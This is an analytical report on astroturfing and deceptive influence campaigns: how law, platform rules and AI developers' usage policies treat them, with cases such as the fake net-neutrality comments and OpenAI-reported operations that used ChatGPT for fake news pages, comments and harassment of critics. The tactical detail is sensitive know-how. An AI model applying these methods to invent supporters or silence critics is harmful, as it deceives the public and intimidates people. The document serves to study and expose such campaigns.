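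A much larger case followed in November 2026. VOA Chinese's *Shein to Pay $100 Million to Settle US FTC Claims Over Deceptive Practices* (2026) describes allegations that the online clothing retailer systematically published positive reviews while suppressing or deleting negative ones. The settlement also covers late deliveries, poor customer service and false claims about where cotton came from, so the $100 million is not for suppressing reviews alone. A judge must still approve it. Shein told the Associated Press that the agreement was not an admission of liability (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations over deceptive practices*).

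American law has more gaps when a campaign is political. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, advertisers should disclose connections that would affect how people judge an endorsement, and election law requires many political advertisements to name who paid for them. But federal lobbying law does not require companies to report what they spend on persuading people to contact their representatives, so much of what "astroturfing" originally described falls outside the disclosure rules.

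### Millions of comments in other people's names

New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, published the results of an investigation into such a campaign in May 2021. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission had asked for public comments on repealing its net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments, of which nearly 18 million were fake.

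The country's largest broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal through an industry group that wanted to create an appearance of widespread public support. The comments cost $4.2 million. The group relied on lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's details by offering rewards such as gift cards and prize draws. These firms were supposed to ask people whether they would add their names to a comment, but they mostly made up the responses or reused names and addresses they already had. More than 8.5 million comments went to the commission in the names of real people who had not agreed to them. The campaign also sent over half a million letters to Congress.

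The other side's numbers were no more reliable. A 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under invented names.

Three of the lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in total. The investigators did not find that the broadband companies had broken the law because, despite warning signs, there was no evidence that the companies knew about the fraud. The lead generators therefore paid for impersonating people and fabricating their consent. If they had used gift cards to recruit 8.5 million willing signatories, the comments would still have misled the regulator about spontaneous public feeling, but the case against the lead generators would have been much weaker.

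The Attorney General's finding depended on whether the named people had agreed, not on the fact that many of the fake comments repeated the same few texts.

### European rules on manipulation, labels and sponsors

European consumer law forbids a trader to pose as a consumer, and since May 2022 it has also expressly banned fake reviews. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates manipulation itself. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, it must do so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or social or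 economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

This definition combines several of the philosophical accounts of manipulation, but its conditions about harm and changed decisions make it narrow. Posts from fifty invented residents praising safe tap water are deceptive, but it would be hard to show that they caused significant harm. If the water were contaminated and the posts persuaded parents to keep giving it to their children, the case that they meet the definition would be far stronger.

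Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires AI developers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, and to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving developers of existing systems more time to add the machine-readable marks.

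The water company could use this exception for a page of answers that an assistant drafted, the company's scientists checked and the company published as its own. An AI label would in any case do little to fix an astroturfing campaign, because readers would learn from it that software had written Katie's post but not that the water company had ordered it.

Since October 2025, the EU's regulation on political advertising has required political advertisements to carry a label that identifies the sponsor and the election, vote or law they concern. Readers must also be able to find out how much the sponsor spent and whether it targeted particular groups. The regulation covers messages designed to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process, even if they don't come from a party, so it could apply to a water company that paid to promote posts against a new testing law. It does not cover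 opinions that people express in a personal capacity. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU instead of working under these rules. Some of that persuasion may have moved into unpaid posts, where a sponsor is harder to identify.

### Lawsuits meant to silence critics

A company can also sue its critics. Lawyers call such a suit a SLAPP, short for strategic lawsuit against public participation, if it is baseless or abusive. The company does not need to win, since the cost and worry of defending the case may make the critic give up.

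California has had a law against such suits since 1992, and most US states now have one, though there is no federal equivalent. In California, a defendant can ask the court early on to strike out a claim by showing that it arises from speech on a public issue. The claimant must then show a probability of winning. If the claimant cannot, the court dismisses the claim and the claimant normally pays the defendant's legal fees, which puts some of the financial risk back on the company.

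The EU adopted its own directive in 2024, often called Daphne's Law after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese investigative journalist who was facing more than 40 lawsuits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. It lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make the claimant pay the costs and impose penalties. Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers only civil cases with cross-border implications, so it might not protect a parent sued by a local company unless national law goes further. In 2023, the UK Parliament gave England and Wales a narrower protection, for cases about the reporting of economic crime.

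These laws mostly help after someone has filed a claim. A parent who gets a frightening letter from a lawyer may delete her posts before any case reaches court. The FTC's ban on groundless legal threats covers such letters, but only when they are sent in response to reviews.

### Why platforms look at accounts before content

Platforms can act sooner than courts, and they usually check first whether the accounts are genuine. In December 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, described coordinated inauthentic behaviour as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. In 2019 Facebook narrowed the definition to its current focus on fake accounts.

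In 2019, the researcher Camille François published a framework that divides deceptive campaigns into actors, behaviour and content, or ABC. Actors are the people responsible, such as a government agency posing as a local newspaper. Behaviour means their methods, such as running forty accounts from one office. Content is what they publish. Pamment later added how far the material spreads and what effect it has, which matter more to a communicator deciding whether to respond.

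Platforms have practical reasons to consider actors and behaviour before content. Much of what fake accounts post is opinion, or true, or copied from real users, so a rule against the content would also silence people who sincerely believe it. Moderators would also have to settle political arguments in dozens of languages. Login records, shared devices and accounts created within minutes of one another are better evidence of deception, and they remain useful when an assistant words every post differently. In the water company's case, a platform could remove the fake accounts that complain about the late results and leave up the accounts of parents who make the same complaint.

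Outsiders rarely see the login records, so they largely have to trust the platform's judgement. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in 2020 that the boundary between coordinated inauthentic behaviour and ordinary online organising was unclear. Activists, fans and political campaigners all coordinate, and many use pseudonyms. Meta's emphasis on fake accounts gives a clearer boundary, but it misses deceptive campaigns that use real ones.

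Other platforms draw the line in slightly different places:

- **X** prohibits using its service to artificially amplify or suppress information. Its rules have extended to people who coordinate artificial engagement even if each has only one account. Pseudonyms and clearly labelled parody accounts are acceptable.
- **YouTube** has no single rule equivalent to Meta's. It relies on policies against spam, impersonation and artificially increased views, likes or comments, while its parent company, Google, investigates coordinated influence operations across its services.
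- **TikTok** bans covert influence operations, in which networks of accounts work together to mislead people or its systems and to influence public discussion.

Facebook is stricter than X about pseudonyms, since it expects people to use the name they go by in everyday life. A dissident who cannot safely publish criticism under her own name could therefore break Facebook's rules by using a pseudonym, even if she deceives no one about public opinion.

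Meta prohibits people from misusing its reporting tools to harass or silence others, and since 2021 it has removed whole networks for mass reporting. YouTube reviews flagged videos against its guidelines instead of removing them automatically. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded reports, then temporarily stop processing their reports if they continue. This rule would work better against one persistent complainer than against two hundred employees who each file a single false report.

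### Employees who post under their own names

Suppose the water company instead asks those two hundred employees to defend it on social media. Every account belongs to a real person who uses her own name, so the campaign is not coordinated inauthentic behaviour under Meta's definition. It might have met the 2018 version of that definition if the employees misled readers about what they were doing.

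A post that begins "I work at the treatment plant, and here is how we test the water" would satisfy nearly all the rules. The speaker discloses her interest and tells readers something she is well placed to know. If she leaves out her job, readers will take her for an ordinary customer. That would violate PRSA's code. It could also violate American law, under which an employee's promotional post is a testimonial that the company must not spread without clear disclosure. FTC staff accept short phrases such as "my company's", but not a label that readers must click to see.

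Even with disclosure, readers may overestimate the company's support. FTC staff warn that insider reviews can be deceptive even with disclosures if they noticeably raise a product's average star rating, because many shoppers look only at the rating. Similarly, two hundred employees could push a hashtag up the trending list without most readers seeing their job titles. X's rule on coordinated amplification fits this problem better than Meta's.

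Employees also may not mean what they post. One who fears for her job may copy the company's script word for word. None of these rules reliably protects readers from that, and a platform could hardly detect it. A company would make a fairer request by giving employees accurate information, asking them to state where they work, letting them use their own words and making it easy to decline.

### Where the rules leave gaps

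| Question | Public relations codes | US law | EU law | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the speaker honestly identified? | Members must reveal their sponsors | Company insiders must disclose their ties in testimonials | Traders may not pose as consumers; political adverts must name sponsors | Bans on deceptive fake accounts; rules on pseudonyms differ |
| Is the support shown real? | No front groups or hired "volunteers" | No invented customers or fake followers bought for commercial gain | No fake consumer reviews | No fake networks or artificial engagement |
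| Is the content true and fair? | Duties of accuracy; some misleading omissions count | Bans on deceptive commercial claims | Bans on misleading commercial practices | Content rules vary; rules on behaviour apply even to true posts |
| Does it offer reasons? | No specific duty | No specific duty | Only a ban on seriously harmful manipulation by AI | No specific duty |
| Can critics still speak? | IPRA recognises everyone's right to state their case | Protection for reviewers; state laws on abusive suits | Early dismissal of some abusive suits; limits on unfounded reports | Rules against harassment and misuse of reporting tools |

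The row on reasons has the fewest entries, which is probably for the best, because a law requiring every public statement to contain an argument would ban most slogans. The shortage of rules on fairness is harder to accept. Most of these rules would hardly restrict a company that told parents to ignore "activists" who mention its late results, as long as it signed the warning and made no threats.

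The FTC's ban on fake testimonials applies only to businesses that sell goods or services, so a campaign group could invent fifty supporters of a new law without breaching it. The group would violate most platforms' rules, but losing an account is a small penalty. The broadband companies' escape from punishment suggests that clients can also protect themselves by not asking questions.

The law is especially unclear about the software that writes the text. In 2024 the FTC reached a settlement with Rytr, an AI writing service that could turn a few words from a user into a detailed customer review. The agency reversed its position in December 2025, and DLA Piper reported that a new order found the company not responsible for any such reviews. A client who publishes fake reviews can still be liable, but an AI developer that wants its assistant to refuse to write them must rely mainly on its own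 rules.

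## What AI developers' own rules allow and prohibit

AI developers publish two kinds of rules about what their assistants may help with. A usage policy binds customers, who can lose access if they break it. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how the assistant should act, and the developer trains the assistant to match it.

Developers need rules for users as well as for the assistant because the assistant sees little of what happens to its work. Claude may write twenty posts about tap water for a water company without knowing that the company plans to publish them under invented names. The company would then break the usage policy even though Claude had done nothing wrong.

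Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its models, including businesses that build products on Claude and their customers. Anthropic monitors use and may warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That total covers all its policies, so it doesn't show how many of the users were running influence operations.

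### Anthropic's rules on deceptive campaigns

ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, dates Anthropic's current policy to 12 November 2026. One section of the policy has six clauses on deceptive campaigns and artificial activity.

The clause on false identities bans fake people, accounts, media outlets and organisations that mislead readers about where a message comes from, how widely a view is held, or whether they are talking to a human. It names sockpuppets, astroturfing and fake reviews. The fifty invented residents' posts break the rule even if every sentence in them is true, because they mislead readers about how widely a view is held. The clause requires an intention to mislead, so it should not affect a novelist's characters or the imaginary angry customer in a staff training exercise.

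Another clause bans hiding who sponsors a message, and the next bans networks of outlets that only look independent. The water company could not use Claude to fill five "local news" sites with reassuring stories while hiding that it ran them. It could still send a press release to real newspapers, because their editors know where it came from and decide whether to print it.

Anthropic's clause on search engines and AI systems addresses a newer tactic, publishing material to influence what those systems tell people. It forbids this if the material misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence. For example, a company could create a dozen sites that pose as unconnected water testers and all confirm the same result. If a parent asks a chatbot whether her water is safe, the chatbot may search the web and take the sites for independent evidence, and the parent might never look at them herself.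 The company may still publish a clear page under its own name and hope that chatbots find it.

Users also may not build, improve or maintain tools for deceptive campaigns. Without this clause, a programmer who never asked Claude to write anything false could still ask it for software that creates accounts and varies the wording of posts. The clause is harder to apply when the same code has honest uses. A program that schedules posts for a company's five official accounts could also schedule them for the accounts of five fake residents. A feature that hides that one operator runs all the accounts would be much stronger evidence of the program's purpose. The last clause bans marketing, selling or raising money for any of this work, so an agency could not use Claude to write a brochure for its astroturfing service.

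Other parts of the policy fill some of the gaps. A ban on misleading information about people, organisations or events could apply to a history of the water tests that left out the late publication. Another clause bans products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. Its wording resembles Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, but unlike Article 5, the clause doesn't require significant harm.

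Anthropic also forbids users to get around other platforms' terms, so what its policy prohibits depends partly on the platform. A campaign by two hundred employees to promote one hashtag on X might break Anthropic's policy, because X's rules on coordinated amplification are broader than Meta's. A dissident who used Claude to help her post under a pseudonym on Facebook might also break it, which seems a bad result.

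### Ghostwriters and hidden sponsors

The sponsorship clause forbids users to "misrepresent or intentionally conceal" who sponsors content meant to influence public opinion, officials or other decision-makers. Read literally, the clause could cover ordinary ghostwriting, such as when Claude drafts a minister's speech or a company director's letter to a regulator. The policy doesn't define sponsorship or make an exception for ghostwriting.

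A narrower reading is more plausible. People normally use "sponsor" for whoever pays for a message or stands behind it, and the minister stands openly behind her speech. Anthropic separately requires users to disclose AI involvement in particular situations, such as when a chatbot talks to the public or a model's recommendation affects someone's medical treatment. Those requirements would be largely unnecessary if every letter Claude drafted already needed a label.

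The policy's history supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade users to present results as human-generated, which, read literally, covered the director's letter. The current version focuses on false identities and on convincing people that they are interacting with a human. It still bans submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". That clause also mentions plagiarism and was probably written with students and authors in mind, but Anthropic has not limited it to them.

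Even the narrow reading would prohibit some common public relations work. The water company could not use Claude to write an opinion article that a friendly professor would publish without mentioning the company. Twenty real customers could sign a letter Claude drafted for the company, but only if the letter disclosed the company's role. A think tank would break the rule if it hid a donor who had commissioned a report to influence legislators. A donor who gives to the think tank's general funds and has no say over the report is harder to classify.

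The rule's wording arguably covers the dissident too, because she pays for her own pamphlet and deliberately hides who is behind it. A sensible reviewer would leave her alone, but her protection depends on that reviewer's judgment. Anthropic could protect her by adding an exception for people who withhold their own names without inventing a false identity or hiding a paid interest.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* addresses ghostwriting more directly and allows campaigns to use the company's models to draft speeches, scripts and talking points for a person to deliver.

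### Watching critics and reporting them

Anthropic bans tracking a person's online activities, communications or associations without their consent. The ban covers old posts as well as live monitoring, and users may not build tools for such tracking. But the policy exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation and journalism, as long as nobody uses them for a banned purpose.

Under these rules, the water company may ask how many posts this week mention poisoning, what they claim, and how many complain about the late results. It may not ask for a daily log of posts by the parent who first noticed the delay. This roughly matches Pamment's advice to British officials to follow keywords and hashtags rather than individuals.

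Journalists are a harder case because the ban has no exception for people in public roles. Press officers have long read what reporters write about their employers, and Anthropic seems unlikely to want to stop them. Yet an alert for everything a particular reporter posts, like the tax authority's alerts for key journalists, is close to what the clause forbids. A press office can mostly avoid the problem by searching for coverage of the organisation instead of tracking individual reporters.

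The company also wants to know who runs the fake accounts. Anthropic bans unmasking anonymous people or compiling dossiers on them in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Looking for signs that forty accounts share an operator should be acceptable if the company only wants to give the evidence to the platform, but it would not be acceptable to identify a parent behind one of the accounts so that a lawyer can frighten her.

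The rule on censorship forbids identifying specific content to censor only when this is done "on behalf of a government organization". Anthropic introduced this wording in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) and explained that the rule applied in every country where it offered its products. A private water company could compile a list of posts it wanted a platform to remove without breaking the rule, but a city-owned one might break it by doing the same. It is also unclear whether the rule covers government referrals like those during the 2024 British riots, because a government chooses the posts but moderators apply their own terms.

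As of April 2026, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* barred agents from, for example, creating artificial likes and comments, coordinating harassment, automating influence operations and reporting people or content in bulk. The FTC's rule on reviews does not cover mass reporting.

The rule against bulk reporting has no exception for accurate reports. The water company may have good evidence against forty fake accounts, but an agent that filed forty complaints would still be reporting in bulk. An employee could instead check the evidence and send the platform one documented report. This takes little extra time and protects real parents whom the agent might have mistaken for part of the network.

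The guidance also bars mass surveillance across several websites in order to contact people or take other targeted action. An agent that searched every platform for worried parents and replied to each might break this rule even if its replies were accurate and carried the company's name.

### OpenAI's ban on campaigning and lobbying

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, has less detail about deception but is stricter about politics. It bans customers from using OpenAI's services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. It also bans political campaigning and lobbying, even when honest.

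OpenAI defines political campaigning as scaled messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, organise events or think up slogans, but not to produce campaign emails, posts or comments for distribution, run a chatbot for voters, or decide which voter should get which message. Tailored messages are prohibited even if a person checks each one. The restrictions apply to all users, including volunteers.

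| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing supporters | Banned, along with tools and sales pitches for doing it | Banned as deception; the campaign guidance names fake endorsements, testimonials and comments |
| Hiding a sponsor | Banned if the message is meant to influence the public or decision-makers | No specific clause |
| Honest campaign emails and posts | Allowed | Banned at scale |
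| Honest lobbying | Allowed | Banned |
| Monitoring critics | Allowed in aggregate; tracking a person needs consent | No monitoring or profiling of private or sensitive information without authorisation |
| Mass reporting | Agents may not report in bulk | No specific clause, though harassment and intimidation are banned |
| Exceptions | Certain government customers | Approved partners, case by case |

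Suppose the late test results led to a local referendum on taking the water company into public ownership. Claude could help the company write a signed and accurate mailing against the proposal. Under OpenAI's restrictions, ChatGPT could help with the director's speech but not with the mailing. If the city council were considering stricter testing rules instead, the company would have to guess whether a letter to councillors counts as lobbying, because OpenAI defines campaigning in detail but does not define lobbying in either document.

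OpenAI says its limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The concern about scale is reasonable, because ten thousand individually tailored emails could change a local vote even if all of them were true. But the ban also deprives a small residents' group of help that a company with its own press office hardly needs.

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy relies more on the user's purpose. When the aim is to deceive, it bans impersonating someone without disclosure, making misleading claims about democratic processes, and claiming that AI-generated content is solely a person's work. Google may allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit is large enough. A director who signs an AI-drafted letter would probably comply, since he makes no claim about how it was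 written.

### What developers tell the assistant to do

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The 27 October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. Below them are OpenAI's system rules, then instructions from the business that built the application, then instructions from the user, and finally defaults that the context can change. A public relations agency that builds a writing tool on an OpenAI model can therefore tell the model to sound like the agency's client, but cannot switch off a root rule. Among its highest-level commitments, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes.

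According to the same document, the assistant cannot enforce the usage policy by itself because spam and scams depend on how people use text after the model has written it. OpenAI therefore deals with them mainly at the system level. Astroturfing also depends on how people use the text.

Under the 2025 version, the assistant was generally supposed to assume the best and help when a user's intentions were unclear. It was never to ask about those intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. This makes some sense because most users are honest and a dishonest one can lie. But it would have been useful to ask the water company's director whose names would appear on the twenty posts. The rule allowed that question if the assistant needed the answer to write in the right voice, and the answer might also have revealed the deception.

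A behaviour document can also permit what a usage policy forbids. The February 2025 Model Spec prohibited the targeted manipulation of political views, as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It allowed persuasive political writing for a broad audience. ChatGPT could therefore write an essay in favour of a candidate, but a customer who turned the essay into a mass mailing would break the usage policy. Training a model on such a rule does not guarantee that it will comply. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' documents, found that GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation than on average.

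OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is reorganised around underlying values so that models can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The five values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same.

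Two of the additions apply to influence campaigns. The model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly, so an agent that is not allowed to write fake testimonials cannot have another agent write them. The model may also point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it leaves the decision to them. For example, it could warn the director that a signed statement that ignored the late results would look evasive, and then help him write the statement he wanted.

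Mowshowitz criticises the new version because its examples are too obvious to teach the model how to handle difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for counter-messaging, where a model can easily recognise fake customers as manipulation but may struggle to judge a letter that many real customers have signed.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It relies more on explaining the reasons for good behaviour than on fixed rules, though it keeps some fixed rules for especially dangerous requests. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should not influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason. The constitution also includes a check much like the publicity test: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it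 is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

These honesty standards apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. When a user asks for a persuasive essay, both of them know that Claude is arguing a side, so it isn't lying. The constitution treats whether Claude should help a user deceive somebody else as a question about harm, so Claude has to weigh the likely damage against the benefits. In the case of the fifty invented residents, applying the constitution takes judgement, while the usage policy gives a quick and certain answer. The constitution is more useful for requests that the policy's clauses don't cover.

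### From banning politics to banning deception

Early rules sometimes banned whole types of product. In February 2021, according to the change log in its usage policies, OpenAI clarified its ban on tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts. In November 2022 it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and began relying on automated and manual monitoring.

By 2023, OpenAI had banned political campaigning, except by grassroots advocacy groups, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The ban covered producing campaign material in high volumes, aiming it at particular demographic groups and building campaign chatbots. OpenAI later explained that it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet policy, quoted this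 explanation and reported that its own researchers had made targeted campaign adverts with ChatGPT in about five minutes.

Anthropic began with an even broader ban. The June 2024 version of its policy forbade using Claude to promote any political candidate, party, issue or position, to lobby officials, or to try to sway public opinion on specific legislation. A health charity could not have asked Claude for a leaflet supporting a smoking ban, and the water company's customers could not have asked for a letter urging their councillor to vote for stricter tests. The policy made little distinction between an honest letter from one resident and a hidden campaign by an industry group.

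Anthropic narrowed its broad ban the following year. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company said it had adopted the ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes, and that it still took those risks seriously. But users had complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic restricted political uses only if they were deceptive or disruptive, or involved targeting voters.

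The change did more to permit honest advocacy than to tighten the rules on lying. The 2024 policy already banned fake personas, fake reviews and misleading campaigns to discredit people. The 2026 version adds clauses on hidden sponsors, outlets that only appear independent, and the sources that AI systems draw on. It came two months after Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which included influence operations among the misuse the company had disrupted. The current section on democratic processes has no clause specifically about targeting voters, but the rules on privacy and surveillance still limit the profiles a campaign could build.

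A ban on deception is harder to enforce than the broad ban, but fairer to honest users, whom the broad ban punished for things that weren't wrong. A reviewer applying the broad ban only had to recognise an appeal to vote for someone, which she could do by reading it. To find out whether the campaign behind the appeal is honest, she may need to know who paid for it and which accounts will publish it, and the conversation with Claude may not include either fact.

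### Persuasion and OpenAI's release tests

In April 2025, OpenAI decided to rely more heavily on its terms of use to control persuasion. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests new models for severe risks before release. Since December 2023, the framework had tracked four such risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI could not release a model that still scored above "medium" on any of them after safeguards were added.

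The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from its tracked risks. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, its ban on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

There is a reasonable case for this. The skill that makes a fake local resident convincing also helps a doctor explain a vaccine, so OpenAI can learn little from a persuasiveness score about how much harm a model will do. The harm depends largely on who uses the model, how openly and at what scale, and terms of use can address those factors.

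Critics thought OpenAI was giving up a useful warning. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the decision was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI can also enforce its terms of use only against customers it can observe. In August 2025, it released two open-weight models, which organisations can run and customise on their own computers, according to its *Model Release Notes*. People can use these models for astroturfing without an OpenAI account, so the company has no account to close. Its best chance to find and reduce the models' risks is before release. The critics therefore have the stronger argument on testing, even if a high score alone would be a poor reason to withhold a model.

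### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to the public mission and legal authority of "certain governmental customers", but only if it judges that the contract and its safeguards sufficiently reduce the potential harm. OpenAI can make case-by-case exceptions for any partner it approves, and it requires its review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses.

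Governments have lawful duties that rules for the general public would obstruct. An intelligence agency investigating a foreign influence operation may have to track individual operators without their consent, which Anthropic's policy otherwise forbids. Courts and legislatures have ways to supervise the agency that they lack for an ordinary customer. A developer that refused all exceptions might also lose the work to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

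But governments also have unusual power to silence critics and their own reasons to run covert campaigns. Anthropic's clause lists no restrictions that a contract must keep, so as written, the company could relax even the bans on censorship and deceptive campaigns. Anthropic alone judges whether the safeguards are adequate, and it has a commercial interest in the contract. Outsiders cannot check its judgement unless someone publishes the terms.

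The clause does not show that Anthropic has ever relaxed those bans. When Anthropic announced its first exceptions for governments in June 2024, it listed detecting covert influence campaigns among the permitted uses and said that its restrictions on disinformation campaigns and censorship would remain. The current policy does not include that assurance.

OpenAI requires all its national security customers to preserve human judgement in high-stakes decisions, and prohibits them from using its tools for mass domestic surveillance or to evade legal obligations and oversight. None of these limits expressly prevents a government from running fake accounts aimed at people in another country, if its own law allows it. Either company could largely settle the matter by listing covert influence and the suppression of criticism among the uses that no contract can permit.

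## Campaigns that crossed the line

AI developers can see what people ask their assistants to do, but often can't see who is paying for the work. OpenAI and Anthropic investigate accounts that seem to be running deceptive campaigns, ban them, and describe some of the cases in threat reports. Journalists and campaign groups start from suspicious posts and try to trace the client, often without learning whether an AI model wrote the posts, or which one. Many of the campaigns they have exposed defended someone against critics, as the water company's director wants to do.

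### How far a campaign spreads

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before he joined the company. The scale has six categories and relies on what outsiders can observe while a campaign is running.

| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The material stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
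| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news outlets carry it |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

The false claim about poisoned water would be in category 1 if it stayed in one town's Facebook group, category 4 if newspapers printed it, and category 6 if the council shut off the supply because of it.

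The scale records where material has spread, not how many people saw or believed it. In its February 2026 threat report, OpenAI put one campaign in category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina had published some of its articles, although its fake Facebook pages typically had only a few hundred followers. OpenAI put another in category 3 because no mainstream outlet seemed to have picked it up. That campaign supplied posts to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

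In the Rybar case, one user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of each account's following probably mattered most. That is plausible, although six tweets with different wording are weak evidence. If it is right, generating more text with an assistant does not by itself bring a client more readers.

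### An arrested man's invented defenders

In 2025, Argentine police arrested Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom press reports describe as an alleged cult leader. A group of ChatGPT users set out to defend him in an operation that OpenAI named "Trolling Stone". They worked from several countries, very likely including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. The user in Pakistan had links to someone who ran such campaigns for hire.

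The operators asked ChatGPT for short articles about general news in Argentina, translations of Russian articles about the case, and batches of comments. Some of the articles appeared on Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. Other accounts posted the comments in reply, so most of the interaction was between the operation's own accounts. The operation's instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day.

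The operation also targeted *Rolling Stone*'s Argentine edition, which had published an article calling Rudnev an "extravagant guru". Some of the fake accounts commented on the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts about music, accusing it of failing in its journalistic duties. Several comments linked to an article that apparently refuted the magazine's coverage. The article carried the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, but a Russian-speaking member of the operation had edited it with ChatGPT the day before.

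An honest client could have made nearly all of these requests. An arrested man is entitled to answer his critics, and Rudnev's lawyers or followers could have published the same rebuttal under their own names. The campaign clearly failed the questions, among the five, about honest identification and real support, and it would have failed them even if everything it said about Rudnev had been true. It did not stop the magazine from publishing, though the editors had to deal with irrelevant complaints under their music coverage.

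Typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions, comments or shares. OpenAI still placed the operation at the low end of category 4 because of the articles on regional news sites. It could not confirm how those sites came to publish them.

### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's February report also describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who was helping to defend the Chinese Communist Party against critics at home and abroad. In mid-October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

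The user wanted a six-part plan. The first five parts were to spread negative comments about Takaichi, send Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents, stir up anger about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and turn attention to American tariffs. Only the sixth part, positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia, related to what she had said.

ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered the first five topics but not Inner Mongolia, so the campaign seems to have dropped the only part that answered her criticism.

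The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning, but it did not protect Takaichi. The later request is harder to classify because a status report is an internal document and does not persuade the public. It still helps the people running a campaign account for their work and decide what to do next, so an assistant that has refused to plan the campaign has good reason to refuse to help with the report too. However, OpenAI learned most of what it knows about the operation from these reports, and would have learned far less if the user had gone elsewhere after the first refusal.

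The user's other status reports described a much larger effort, which the user called "cyber special operations". According to one, 300 people in a single province were working on it. The reports mentioned thousands of accounts, more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics. Operators had supposedly filed false complaints against dissidents' accounts, published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that public criticism had broken the law. They had also spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, an activist who was still alive.

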